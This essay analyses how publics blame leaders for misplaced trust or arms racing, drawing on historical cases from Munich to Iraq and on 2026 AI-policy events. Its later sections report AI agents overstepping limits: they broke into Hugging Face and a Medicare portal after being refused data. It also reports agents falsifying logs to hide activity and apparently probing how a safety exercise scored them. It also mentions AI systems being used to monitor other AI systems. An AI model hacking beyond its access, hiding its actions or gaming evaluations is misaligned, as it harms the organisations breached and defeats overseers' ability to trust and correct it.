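In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Hitler said he had no further territorial ambitions in Europe. On 15 March 1939 his troops marched into Prague. The breach had a clear date, and the public already knew who had trusted Hitler because newsreels had shown Chamberlain at the airport waving a declaration Hitler had signed.

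Chamberlain's support fell by about 4 points in the polls that spring, a small drop after such a plain betrayal. The British Institute of Public Opinion regularly asked people whether they were in favour of him as prime minister. In the table, the figures up to the occupation of Prague come from a magazine column by Harold Nicolson, a member of parliament, *People and Things* (1939), and the later ones come from a New Zealand newspaper report, the Northern Advocate's *Survey On Chamberlain Popularity* (1940).

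| When | In favour of Chamberlain |
|---|---|
| Two weeks after Munich | 51% |
| February 1939 | Nearly 56% |
| After the occupation of Prague | 52% |
| August 1939, the last month of peace | 53% |
| November 1939, the third month of war | 68% |
| December 1939 | 64% |

Chamberlain was most popular once Britain was at war, when Hitler had clearly broken his word. Perhaps few people felt betrayed because few had believed Hitler's promise that he had no more territorial ambitions. In an October 1938 poll reproduced by the History Learning Site, 93 per cent did not believe it. By February 1939, only 28 per cent expected appeasement, Chamberlain's policy of making concessions to Germany, to bring lasting peace. People who had supported the Munich agreement to postpone a war had little trust in Hitler to begin with.

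Chamberlain lost office in May 1940, after British forces failed to stop Germany from seizing Norway. Ball (2020), in *Two days in the Commons Chamber that took Churchill to No.10*, calls that failure the immediate cause of the debate that led to his resignation, but says many of the government's own supporters linked it to deeper doubts about the war effort and his leadership. The government won the vote by 281 to 200, but 39 of its own MPs voted against it and another 30 to 40 abstained. The Labour Party then refused to join a coalition under Chamberlain, and he resigned on 10 May.

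Chamberlain's opponents tied the defeat to his earlier diplomacy. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Herbert Morrison, who announced that Labour would force a vote, held Chamberlain and two colleagues more responsible than any other three men for failing to avoid war. Morrison also argued that the same failings had appeared in the conduct of the war, according to the official record of the debate (Hansard, 1940). Chamberlain replied that, as head of the government, he accepted "primary responsibility" for its actions.

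Winston Churchill was at least as responsible as Chamberlain for the failed Norway campaign. He was the minister for the navy and chaired the committee that coordinated military operations. Yet Ball notes that critics put little blame on him, and he became prime minister. Churchill could survive the failure that ended Chamberlain's premiership because he had opposed the Munich agreement from the start. But taking part in appeasement did not disqualify a candidate, since Lord Halifax, who had been foreign secretary at the time of Munich, was the other possible successor until he withdrew.

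By July, France had surrendered and Britain was expecting an invasion. Papers Past's *Purge Cabinet*, a newspaper report from that month, describes a survey in which 77 per cent of respondents wanted Chamberlain out of the Cabinet, 57 per cent wanted Halifax, the foreign secretary, out, and 55 per cent wanted Sir Kingsley Wood out. Wood was a former air minister who had never run the Foreign Office, yet he was almost as unpopular as Halifax. Evidently people were angry about a shortage of arms as well as about misplaced trust. Reports by the wartime Ministry of Information support this, noting that in Somerset, soldiers who came back from France without their equipment stirred up feeling against Chamberlain.

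*The Lasting Legacy of Munich* uses diaries that volunteers kept for Mass Observation, a social research project, to argue that the polls are misleading. In the first months of the war, many of the diarists already thought Chamberlain was untrustworthy, ineffectual and weak, mostly because of Munich. On this view, Norway led people to say openly what they had long thought in private. Time reports that the historian Daniel Hucker similarly places the turning point in public opinion at Munich itself rather than at the occupation of Prague.

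People willing to keep a diary for researchers aren't representative of the country. But the polls are unreliable too, and historians of polling doubt their rigour, according to The Independent. If the diaries are the better guide, Munich hurt Chamberlain more than his ratings suggest. Even so, he stayed in office for more than a year after Hitler's betrayal and lost his position only after a defeat. If Hucker is right, many people condemned Chamberlain for the concession itself, before Hitler broke any promise about it.

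Historians also dispute whether Chamberlain made a mistake at all. Peden, in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, traces the popular verdict against him to two books. Three journalists wrote *Guilty Men* in a few days in the summer of 1940, and Churchill's history of the war, whose first volume appeared in 1948, claimed that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could easily have stopped Hitler in 1938. Academic historians have disagreed for six decades, largely because they assume different things about what another policy would have achieved. Andrew Stedman examined alliances, faster rearmament and other alternatives, and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler. Alastair Parker thought Chamberlain had thrown away the chance of an effective deterrent.

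Anyone could see that Hitler had broken his word, but here too, nobody could know whether defying him in 1938 would have turned out better. That uncertainty did little to shield Chamberlain from blame, and the most widely read account of what might have happened came from Churchill, the rival who had replaced him.

Chamberlain may not even have been relying on Hitler's word. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected a war and wanted to delay it until they had rearmed. If so, Munich was not a trust error in the sense used here. But after first meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told his sister in a private letter that the man seemed likely to keep his word. His government also ordered the aircraft with which the Royal Air Force won the Battle of Britain, as Peden points out. Chamberlain's reputation suffered even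 though he had prepared for a betrayal, at least in the air.

### North Korea's frozen reactor

In the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. On 21 October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. Under the agreement, North Korea shut down the reactor, stopped work on the other two and let international inspectors monitor the site. The United States promised fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. President Bill Clinton's administration hoped the agreement would lead North Korea to give up nuclear weapons work entirely.

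North Korea kept the freeze, but it secretly began working on enriched uranium, the other main route to a bomb. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted officials in Pyongyang about the uranium work and reported that the officials had admitted it. North Korea later denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and, on 9 October 2006, tested a nuclear weapon.

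Critics blamed Bill Clinton. When Senator Hillary Clinton attacked President George W. Bush's policy after North Korea's nuclear test, her Republican colleague John McCain replied that the agreement her husband's administration had negotiated was a failure. But Bill Clinton had won re-election in 1996 and had been out of office for 21 months when the public learned of the uranium programme, so voters could no longer punish him. The agreement hurt his reputation and his party's, and it gave opponents of any later deal with North Korea an obvious example to cite.

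Defenders of the agreement answer that it stopped the more advanced of the two programmes for eight years. The reactor and the plutonium extraction plant stood idle from 1994 until the end of 2002. Inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. American intelligence estimated in 2002 that the two unfinished reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 34 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The weapon North Korea tested in 2006 used plutonium, probably from the rods it had reprocessed after the agreement collapsed.

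This defence depends on people giving credit for bombs that North Korea did not build. People can't see those, whereas seismographs around the world recorded the nuclear test.

Whether North Korea cheated also depends on what counts as cheating. The agreement dealt mainly with plutonium. It covered enrichment only indirectly, by committing North Korea to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants. The Americans were also years behind with the promised reactors. A hostile reader would say North Korea took the oil and cheated, while a sympathetic one would say it kept the most important part of the bargain and hedged against the rest.

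Experts disagree just as much about Bush's response. In 2007 a senior American intelligence official told Congress that he had only moderate confidence that North Korea was pursuing enrichment on a scale large enough for weapons. Some critics concluded that Bush had given up a working freeze because of a much less advanced programme. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant, which strengthened the case that it had never meant to stop. If ending the freeze was a hawkish error, it did Bush no visible harm. He won re-election in 2004, while North Korea was turning the rods into material for bombs.

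### A secret germ programme

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet government, however, set up Biopreparat in 1974, after signing the convention but before it took effect. This supposedly civilian network employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and engineered more dangerous strains of disease.

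Outsiders had a clue as early as April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and the dispute over the cause lasted into the 1990s. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, defected to Britain and told British intelligence about a programme ten times larger than it had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, the programme's second-ranking scientist, confirmed this when he defected to the United States in 1992.

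This breach was larger in scale than any of North Korea's, yet no Western leader suffered politically for having trusted the Soviet Union. Nixon had resigned over Watergate in 1974, fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. The Senate had approved the convention with no votes against, so neither party could use it against the other. American and British leaders first raised Pasechnik's evidence with Moscow in private, partly to avoid weakening the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev. By the time the public heard much about the programme, the Soviet Union no longer existed.

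The United States had also given up little by trusting the Soviet Union. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for germ weapons in a country that had nuclear ones, and he ended the American programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with its germ weapons. An opposition has little to campaign on when a breach kills nobody and gives the cheater no obvious advantage. A leader who signed an AI agreement would take a greater political risk, because he would have held back something his country badly wanted.

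The Soviet side made the opposite mistake. Alibekov later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. Soviet scientists had spent almost twenty years racing a competitor that had stopped. Their leaders learned this, if at all, only because an inspection team happened to visit in the Soviet Union's last weeks, and Soviet voters never had the chance to ask why it had taken so long.

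### The missile gap

When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In the Gaither report that autumn, a panel of advisers warned President Dwight Eisenhower of a growing danger. Official forecasts of the Soviet missile force rose quickly and then fell sharply.

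| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Intelligence forecast of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| The same forecast, for 1961 or 1962 | Up to 500 |
| Intelligence estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later accounts of the actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the missile gap a central theme of his presidential campaign. Eisenhower had reasons to doubt the gap, since spy plane photographs of parts of the Soviet Union showed little sign of a large missile force. He could not publish them without revealing how he had got them. Kennedy beat Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon, by 112,827 votes out of more than 68 million. Almost any issue might have decided an election that close, so nobody can show that the missile gap did. But the party that had resisted a faster build-up did lose to a candidate who had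 wrongly accused it of weakness.

In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. In October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a public speech that the United States was well ahead. Journalists could date the mistake and quote Kennedy making it, but he suffered little more than some embarrassment, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

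Voters had little reason to be angry with Kennedy. They saw a stronger country, plenty of work in the missile factories and no war. Kennedy had also taken his numbers from other people, including the air force, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles to make Americans believe in them. Republicans could not easily attack Kennedy, because few of them wanted to campaign for fewer missiles.

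The American build-up may have done greater harm by contributing to the Cuban missile crisis. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American nuclear lead, and this brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Yet the public mostly gave Kennedy credit for how he ended the crisis, much as voters reward disaster relief more than prevention.

Kennedy's claim of a missile gap was an error only if he believed it. Officials briefed him on the real position during the campaign, and scholars still argue about how much he understood and when. If he knew the gap was false, he misled voters and benefited from it. The case is also an imperfect example of a racing error, because the Soviet Union was not holding back by choice. Its first long-range missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and it built hundreds of better ones later in the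 decade.

In the earlier "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, the United States overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet and built up its own to a peak of more than 2,500 bombers. Spy flights later showed that the gap had never existed, but no prominent career ended over the mistake either.

### Iraq

Iraq is the strongest evidence that voters do not automatically forgive hawks. In 2002 and early 2003, the American and British governments said Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to rebuild his nuclear programme. In the foreword to the dossier that set out the British government's case, published on 24 September 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the Iraqi military could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The invasion began on 20 March 2003.

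The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading countries had set up, then searched for the weapons. It reported in the autumn of 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no significant nuclear programme. Saddam had obstructed earlier inspectors and left his neighbours unsure whether he still had such weapons, but he had largely met international demands. Although this was a war rather than an arms race, Bush and Blair treated a rival that had complied as one that was cheating, which is also the misjudgement behind a racing error.

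American opinion turned against the war over several years. Before the invasion, between 47 and 60 per cent supported it, depending on whether the United Nations approved. By April 2007, 58 per cent called the initial attack a mistake. A month later, 61 per cent said the United States should have stayed out.

In Britain, the Butler Review of July 2004 found that the government had drawn stronger conclusions from thin intelligence than it supported, but did not single out anyone for punishment. The Chilcot inquiry was harsher, concluding that Saddam had posed no urgent threat, that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty. It did not report until July 2016, nine years after Blair had left office.

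Voters responded sooner, though not at once. Bush won re-election in November 2004, a month after the Iraq Survey Group's report. Labour won the British election of May 2005, but its majority fell from 167 to 66. In November 2006, with the occupation going badly, the Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress. Other issues affected all these elections, so the losses were not entirely a penalty for the war.

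The Iraq war also helped a politician who had warned against it. Barack Obama had spoken against the invasion in October 2002, when he was a little-known state senator, while Hillary Clinton had voted to authorise it. He constantly used this contrast against her in the 2008 contest for the Democratic nomination. An opponent of confrontation can evidently benefit from having been right, if events prove it while voters still care about the issue.

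The Americans could check whether Saddam had complied because the invasion gave them control of Iraq, its archives and its scientists. Racing on AI gives a government no such access to its rival's data centres.

The missing weapons also explain only part of the anger. More than 4,000 American soldiers had died by the 2008 election. If the occupation had gone quickly and well, outcome bias would probably have led many voters to overlook the false claim. As with Chamberlain, the discovery that Bush had been wrong about a foreign dictator did him less damage than the military failure that followed.

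### What the blamed leaders had in common

| Case | What the leader believed | What was true | When the public learned | Whom critics could name | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Concessions would satisfy Hitler, or at least delay a war | Hitler wanted far more than the Sudetenland | March 1939, within six months | Chamberlain, in office | About 4 points at first, then his office after the defeat in Norway |
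| Agreed Framework | North Korea would give up its weapons programme | It froze plutonium and secretly pursued uranium | October 2002, after eight years | Clinton, out of office | None at the polls, but damage to his reputation |
| Soviet germ programme | The Soviet Union would honour the ban | It greatly expanded its programme | Early 1990s, after about twenty years | Nixon, long out of office | None |
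| Missile gap | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles | It had about four in 1961 | 1961, within a year of the election | Kennedy, in office | Almost none |
| Iraq | Saddam was hiding banned weapons | He had destroyed them | 2003 and 2004, within two years | Bush and Blair, in office | Lost seats for both parties and lasting damage to both reputations |

In these cases, whether a leader trusted a rival too much or too little predicts very little about how much he was blamed. Chamberlain, who trusted too much, and Bush, who trusted too little, were both blamed heavily. Nixon trusted a rival that cheated and Kennedy overestimated one, but neither suffered for it.

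Known dates and names explain more about who was blamed, but they are not enough either. Clinton and Nixon avoided punishment at the polls mainly because the truth came out after they had left office. Kennedy was still in office, and everyone knew what he had said and when the government had abandoned the claim, but no disaster had followed from it. Chamberlain, Bush and Blair were all still in power when voters saw soldiers dying in a failing campaign, and critics could connect the failure to a decision each had defended.

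This fits fairly well with the idea that blame is the product of harm, visibility, attribution and severity, since a leader should escape blame when any factor is near zero. It gives less support to the idea that people judge misplaced trust more severely than misplaced suspicion. Voters judged the politicians who pushed for war in Iraq in 2003 harshly once they could see the harm, the mistake and who was responsible. If AI leaders have more to fear from being cheated than from fueling a race, the more likely reason is that a mistaken decision to race seldom becomes as visible as the mistake in Iraq.

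The harms were very unequal, though. Munich preceded a world war, and the Iraq war killed well over 100,000 people. The Soviet germ programme killed dozens, almost all of them in one Soviet city. Perhaps voters simply punish large disasters, and the other differences in the table don't affect whom they blame. There is no historical pair of a betrayal and a racing error with about the same death toll to test this.

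Five cases would not settle the question even if the harms were equal. Two of them, Munich and Iraq, ended in a heavy penalty. There are ten ways to pick two cases out of five, so an irrelevant feature shared by exactly two cases has a 1 in 10 chance of matching those two. Someone who tries seven unrelated features of this kind has a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one match. The cases are also famous, and were chosen because their outcomes were already known. Their political systems differ too, since the House of Commons could remove Chamberlain in three days, while Bush was safe until the end of a fixed term.

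None of the five shows a leader who turned down a sincere offer of mutual restraint and then suffered a disaster caused by his own country's haste. Such cases may exist but be impossible to prove. In March 1952 Stalin offered the Western powers a united and neutral Germany, and they did not accept. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had firmly opposed the offer, and he comfortably won the next election. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin was sincere. If he was, the refusal helped keep Germany divided for another 38 years, and no leader ever had to answer for it.

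## Who has been blamed for AI incidents and for China's gains

In the summer of 2026, AI systems made by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers. Investigators could date two of these break-ins and trace them to the company. Neither did enough damage to have harmed a political leader much, but they show whom politicians question first when an AI system does something its makers did not intend. Politicians mostly questioned the company. Some criticised governments for having too few rules, and the race between the United States and China hardly came up.

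### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for instance by searching websites and running programs. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the exercise scored them.

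Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted him to investigate, according to *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called decisions by the company's leadership "reckless". *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from other lawmakers.

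*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes the Senate hearing that followed on 30 September. Hawley, who chaired it, wanted AI developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers must. The White House and much of his own party instead prefer voluntary commitments. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about what leading models can do and about incidents like this one.

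Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, criticized the government most sharply. The day before the hearing, President Trump and six technology companies had signed a safety pledge that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal dismissed the pledge as unenforceable because a company could stop being morally bound.

Blumenthal complained that Washington regulates too little, which is different from saying that it races too much. A government could make developers liable for every break-in and still give them all the chips and money it can find. But his warning does resemble one about a cheating rival, because if a company breaks the pledge, everyone will know when Trump signed it and who promised what, and Blumenthal can replay his remarks.

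### The Medicare portal

The other break-in happened first but became public later. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

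Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The Australian government released them on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
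| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office heard about the break-in. It may not have known about the break-in for the first 54 days, but it then waited at least another 29 and wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, visited Altman in California in early September to discuss working together. OpenAI's security team already had the incident on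 file by then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

Australian politicians were angriest about how long OpenAI took to disclose the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Altman declined to attend, and his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened with an apology, quoted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026).

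According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. Telling the agency exposed OpenAI to blame that it might have escaped by keeping quiet, which is one argument for making such reports compulsory. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome such a rule.

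Officials expected questions about their own conduct. On 19 September, a staffer for Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, and the staffer suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The day before, the agency's head of information security had written that he would try to get OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Within about two months, outsiders could use these messages to trace the government's nine-day delay to particular offices. A refused offer of mutual restraint also leaves records, but outsiders could not learn from them what the rival would have done.

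Critics could also have used an earlier decision against the government. In 2025 it dropped plans for ten mandatory rules on the development and use of AI, according to Region (2026). The Straits Times' September article cites analysts who called the government slow to keep up with AI, and an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney who said Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. Nobody has shown that the dropped rules would have stopped an agent running on an American company's computers.

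Albanese used the incident to argue for new rules. On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations from a review by government agencies and announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him calling the direct implications of the incident "minor" and the incident itself "completely unacceptable". The government did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the review showed that Australia already had very good cybersecurity, but the public cannot check that claim.

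One recommendation was to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its AI model from causing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". In Chockler and Halpern's firing squad example, a marksman who doesn't know whether his rifle is loaded gets only a small degree of blame, whereas Burke would judge a developer by what it ought to have known.

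OpenAI will probably face no legal penalty for the June break-in, even though it was publicly blamed and had admitted fault. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a rewritten news report, says that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia could easily blame a foreign company because its government is not trying to build the most capable AI in the world, so no Australian leader had ordered anyone to hurry. The government does want investment from AI companies, and some of its security agencies want them to train models in Australia to gain "access and influence". A government that depends on a developer, or is racing with its help, might have blamed it less harshly.

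### Whether hurry caused the break-ins

Some facts fit the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast. The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found the incident only in a review of billions of agent runs that it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the share of computing power OpenAI uses to make its models behave as intended had "substantially increased", to a low double-digit percentage. The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records and had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Some of the work OpenAI was doing in October was probably worth doing before June.

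But a company can be careless without being in a hurry. Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He may have been protecting the company, but his account is at least as plausible as the idea that OpenAI kept quiet to stay ahead. As journalists describe them, the released emails and the testimony include no instruction to skip a safeguard in order to beat a competitor, and they don't connect the break-ins to anything the White House did to speed up AI.

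Anthropic's agents have broken into other organisations' systems too, although the company told the Sydney hearing it had found no cases involving Australian government systems. Similar failures at two competitors could mean that competition makes both cut corners. They could equally mean that nobody yet knows how to keep such agents within bounds, so a developer with no competitors might have had the same failures.

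Even good statistics might not settle who is to blame for a particular break-in. Suppose there would be five break-ins a year without a race, and the hurry of a race raises that to ten. Half of the ten would have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. An American civil court usually asks whether a cause was more likely than not to have produced the harm. The chance that hurry caused any given break-in is exactly 50%, so it narrowly fails that test for all ten, even though it caused five of them.

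The most useful evidence that a prosecutor or a committee with the power to demand documents could obtain would be a message in which a manager dropped a safeguard because a competitor was about to release a model. To blame a head of government, investigators would also have to show that the manager would have kept the safeguard if the government had not pushed for speed. The problem of many hands makes this harder to show, because companies also hurry to win customers and investors.

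Australians were already uneasy about AI before they heard about Medicare. In an August survey by JWS Research, reported by the Straits Times in October, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. Another 28 per cent were conflicted and 10 per cent were unsure. The newspaper gives no sample size. The figures cover only general views of AI, so they don't show whom Australians would blame for a disaster or whether they would accept slower progress to avoid one. Someone who sees AI as a risk might want stricter rules, or might want their own side to build it first.

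To get clearer answers, a pollster could ask Americans whether they would hold the developer, the president or China most responsible for a specific accident, and then whether the United States should slow down if China would not. The pollster would also need to ask whether the United States should slow down if China would too. Without that third question, the answers would mix people's wish for caution with their distrust of China, and only their wish for caution bears directly on how they would judge an unnecessary race.

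### How officials describe China's gains

On 8 September 2026, the day before Hawley's letter to Altman, three US agencies named six Chinese firms and accused them of extracting capabilities from American AI models. China denied it. One way to extract a capability is to ask a model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the capability from scratch. Earlier in the year, the White House had more broadly accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

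An accusation of this kind is easier to follow than the question of whether a race made a break-in more likely. It has named culprits and victims, and nobody has to imagine what would have happened under another policy. It also describes a deliberate act, whereas Kwon called what happened in Australia accidental.

It is harder to establish how much harm copying did than to establish that it happened. If a Chinese model performs almost as well as an American one, copying could explain all of the similarity or very little of it, because both companies' researchers read many of the same papers. People arguing about theft in public can ignore this difficulty.

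The accusation also isn't evidence of a trust error. The firms are accused of copying, and neither they nor the Chinese government had promised the United States to hold back on AI. The agencies that made the accusation didn't blame any American leader, and they appeared as protectors of American companies. The accusation will probably make voters think that China would cheat on a future agreement, which makes signing one politically riskier.

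### Who let China have the chips

Chip sales are a better test of whether people trace a Chinese gain to an American leader, because the US government decides what companies may sell. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow the country's military and AI developers. When a president permits a sale, there is a record of who made the concession and when.

In November, the criticism came from inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by delays at Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department in restricting exports of certain chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* attributes this to the Associated Press. Asked about the divisions in his administration shortly before he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested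 on Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

On 16 November, within about a week of Bessent's complaint, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to require a licence for shipping such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms might use them through local data centres. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Commerce Department had become the obvious place to direct complaints, though the timing doesn't prove that Bessent's criticism caused the change.

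Senators of both parties then criticized Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on 3 December, according to the Associated Press account in WSVN's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling*. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said national security had been "jeopardized". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, said Huang should be prosecuted if he had committed crimes. Republican senators were strikingly willing to break with Trump, and senators pressed Huang about his closeness to the president, but they directed most of their criticism at Huang.

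Huang's defence is a familiar one in research on shared responsibility. He acknowledged that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that his company had obeyed the export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips, which had ended up there through "our customers' customers' customer". He also said that Nvidia had checked shipments to one customer, Megaspeed, until it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed because of this apparent refusal to cooperate, although it says it has found no proof that the company smuggled chips.

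The hearing is a poor measure of how much blame a concession alone would draw. Smuggling breaks American policy while a permitted sale follows it, but anger over one can spread to the other. Senators also questioned Huang at length about an affair with a businesswoman whom reports had linked to Chinese intelligence. He said he did not believe she was a spy and that he had given her no sensitive information about Nvidia. Huang might have faced milder questioning if the same chips had reached China without a suspected spy being involved.

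The chip dispute gives the blame asymmetry only modest support when compared with the two break-ins. Critics, including some in the president's own party, blamed a department in Washington more readily than anyone blamed an official for OpenAI's agents. But a company's chief executive was the main target in both disputes. Trump could have tightened the chip rules earlier, yet he was mostly criticized indirectly, through Lutnick and Huang.

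### Neither trust nor verify

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the United States can neither trust nor verify China. The phrase reverses "trust, but verify", Ronald Reagan's slogan for arms control with the Soviet Union. Sacks is claiming both that China would probably break an agreement and that Americans could not find out in time.

The accusations about copied models and smuggled chips make many people more willing to believe the first claim, though neither involved a broken promise to hold back. The second claim is partly right, because a determined state could probably defeat today's technical checks. But whistleblowers and spies might still expose a violation, so "cannot verify" is too strong if it means China could be sure of getting away with it.

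Apart from its merits, Sacks's argument appeals to a leader who fears blame, because nobody can fault a president for refusing to sign if nobody could have known whether China would comply. But the argument is slightly weaker if cheating really is impossible to detect, since voters might then never learn of it and a president who signed would be fairly safe. He is most exposed to cheating that inspectors miss at first and a defector reveals later.

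Trump has mostly spoken about the danger of losing the lead. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, citing Fox News, reports that Trump thinks the technology is almost entirely good but has some bad elements that need careful handling. In September, he had agreed to a system for warning China of AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

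People who want a slower pace point to how little control developers have over the systems they already run. Painter told the Senate that agents work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked for openness rather than a slowdown, but if supervision is falling behind, one remedy is to slow development until it catches up. In September, more than 20 countries, including Australia and Singapore, backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced models.

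Sacks could reply that slower American development would help only if China slowed down as well. That is a fair objection to the United States holding back alone, but a weaker objection to offering mutual restraint with inspections. The two errors depend on whether Beijing would accept such an offer, and accidents at OpenAI are not evidence either way.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

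The US and China have agreed to talk about AI and, in principle, to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what either may build. Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, they agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November. The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

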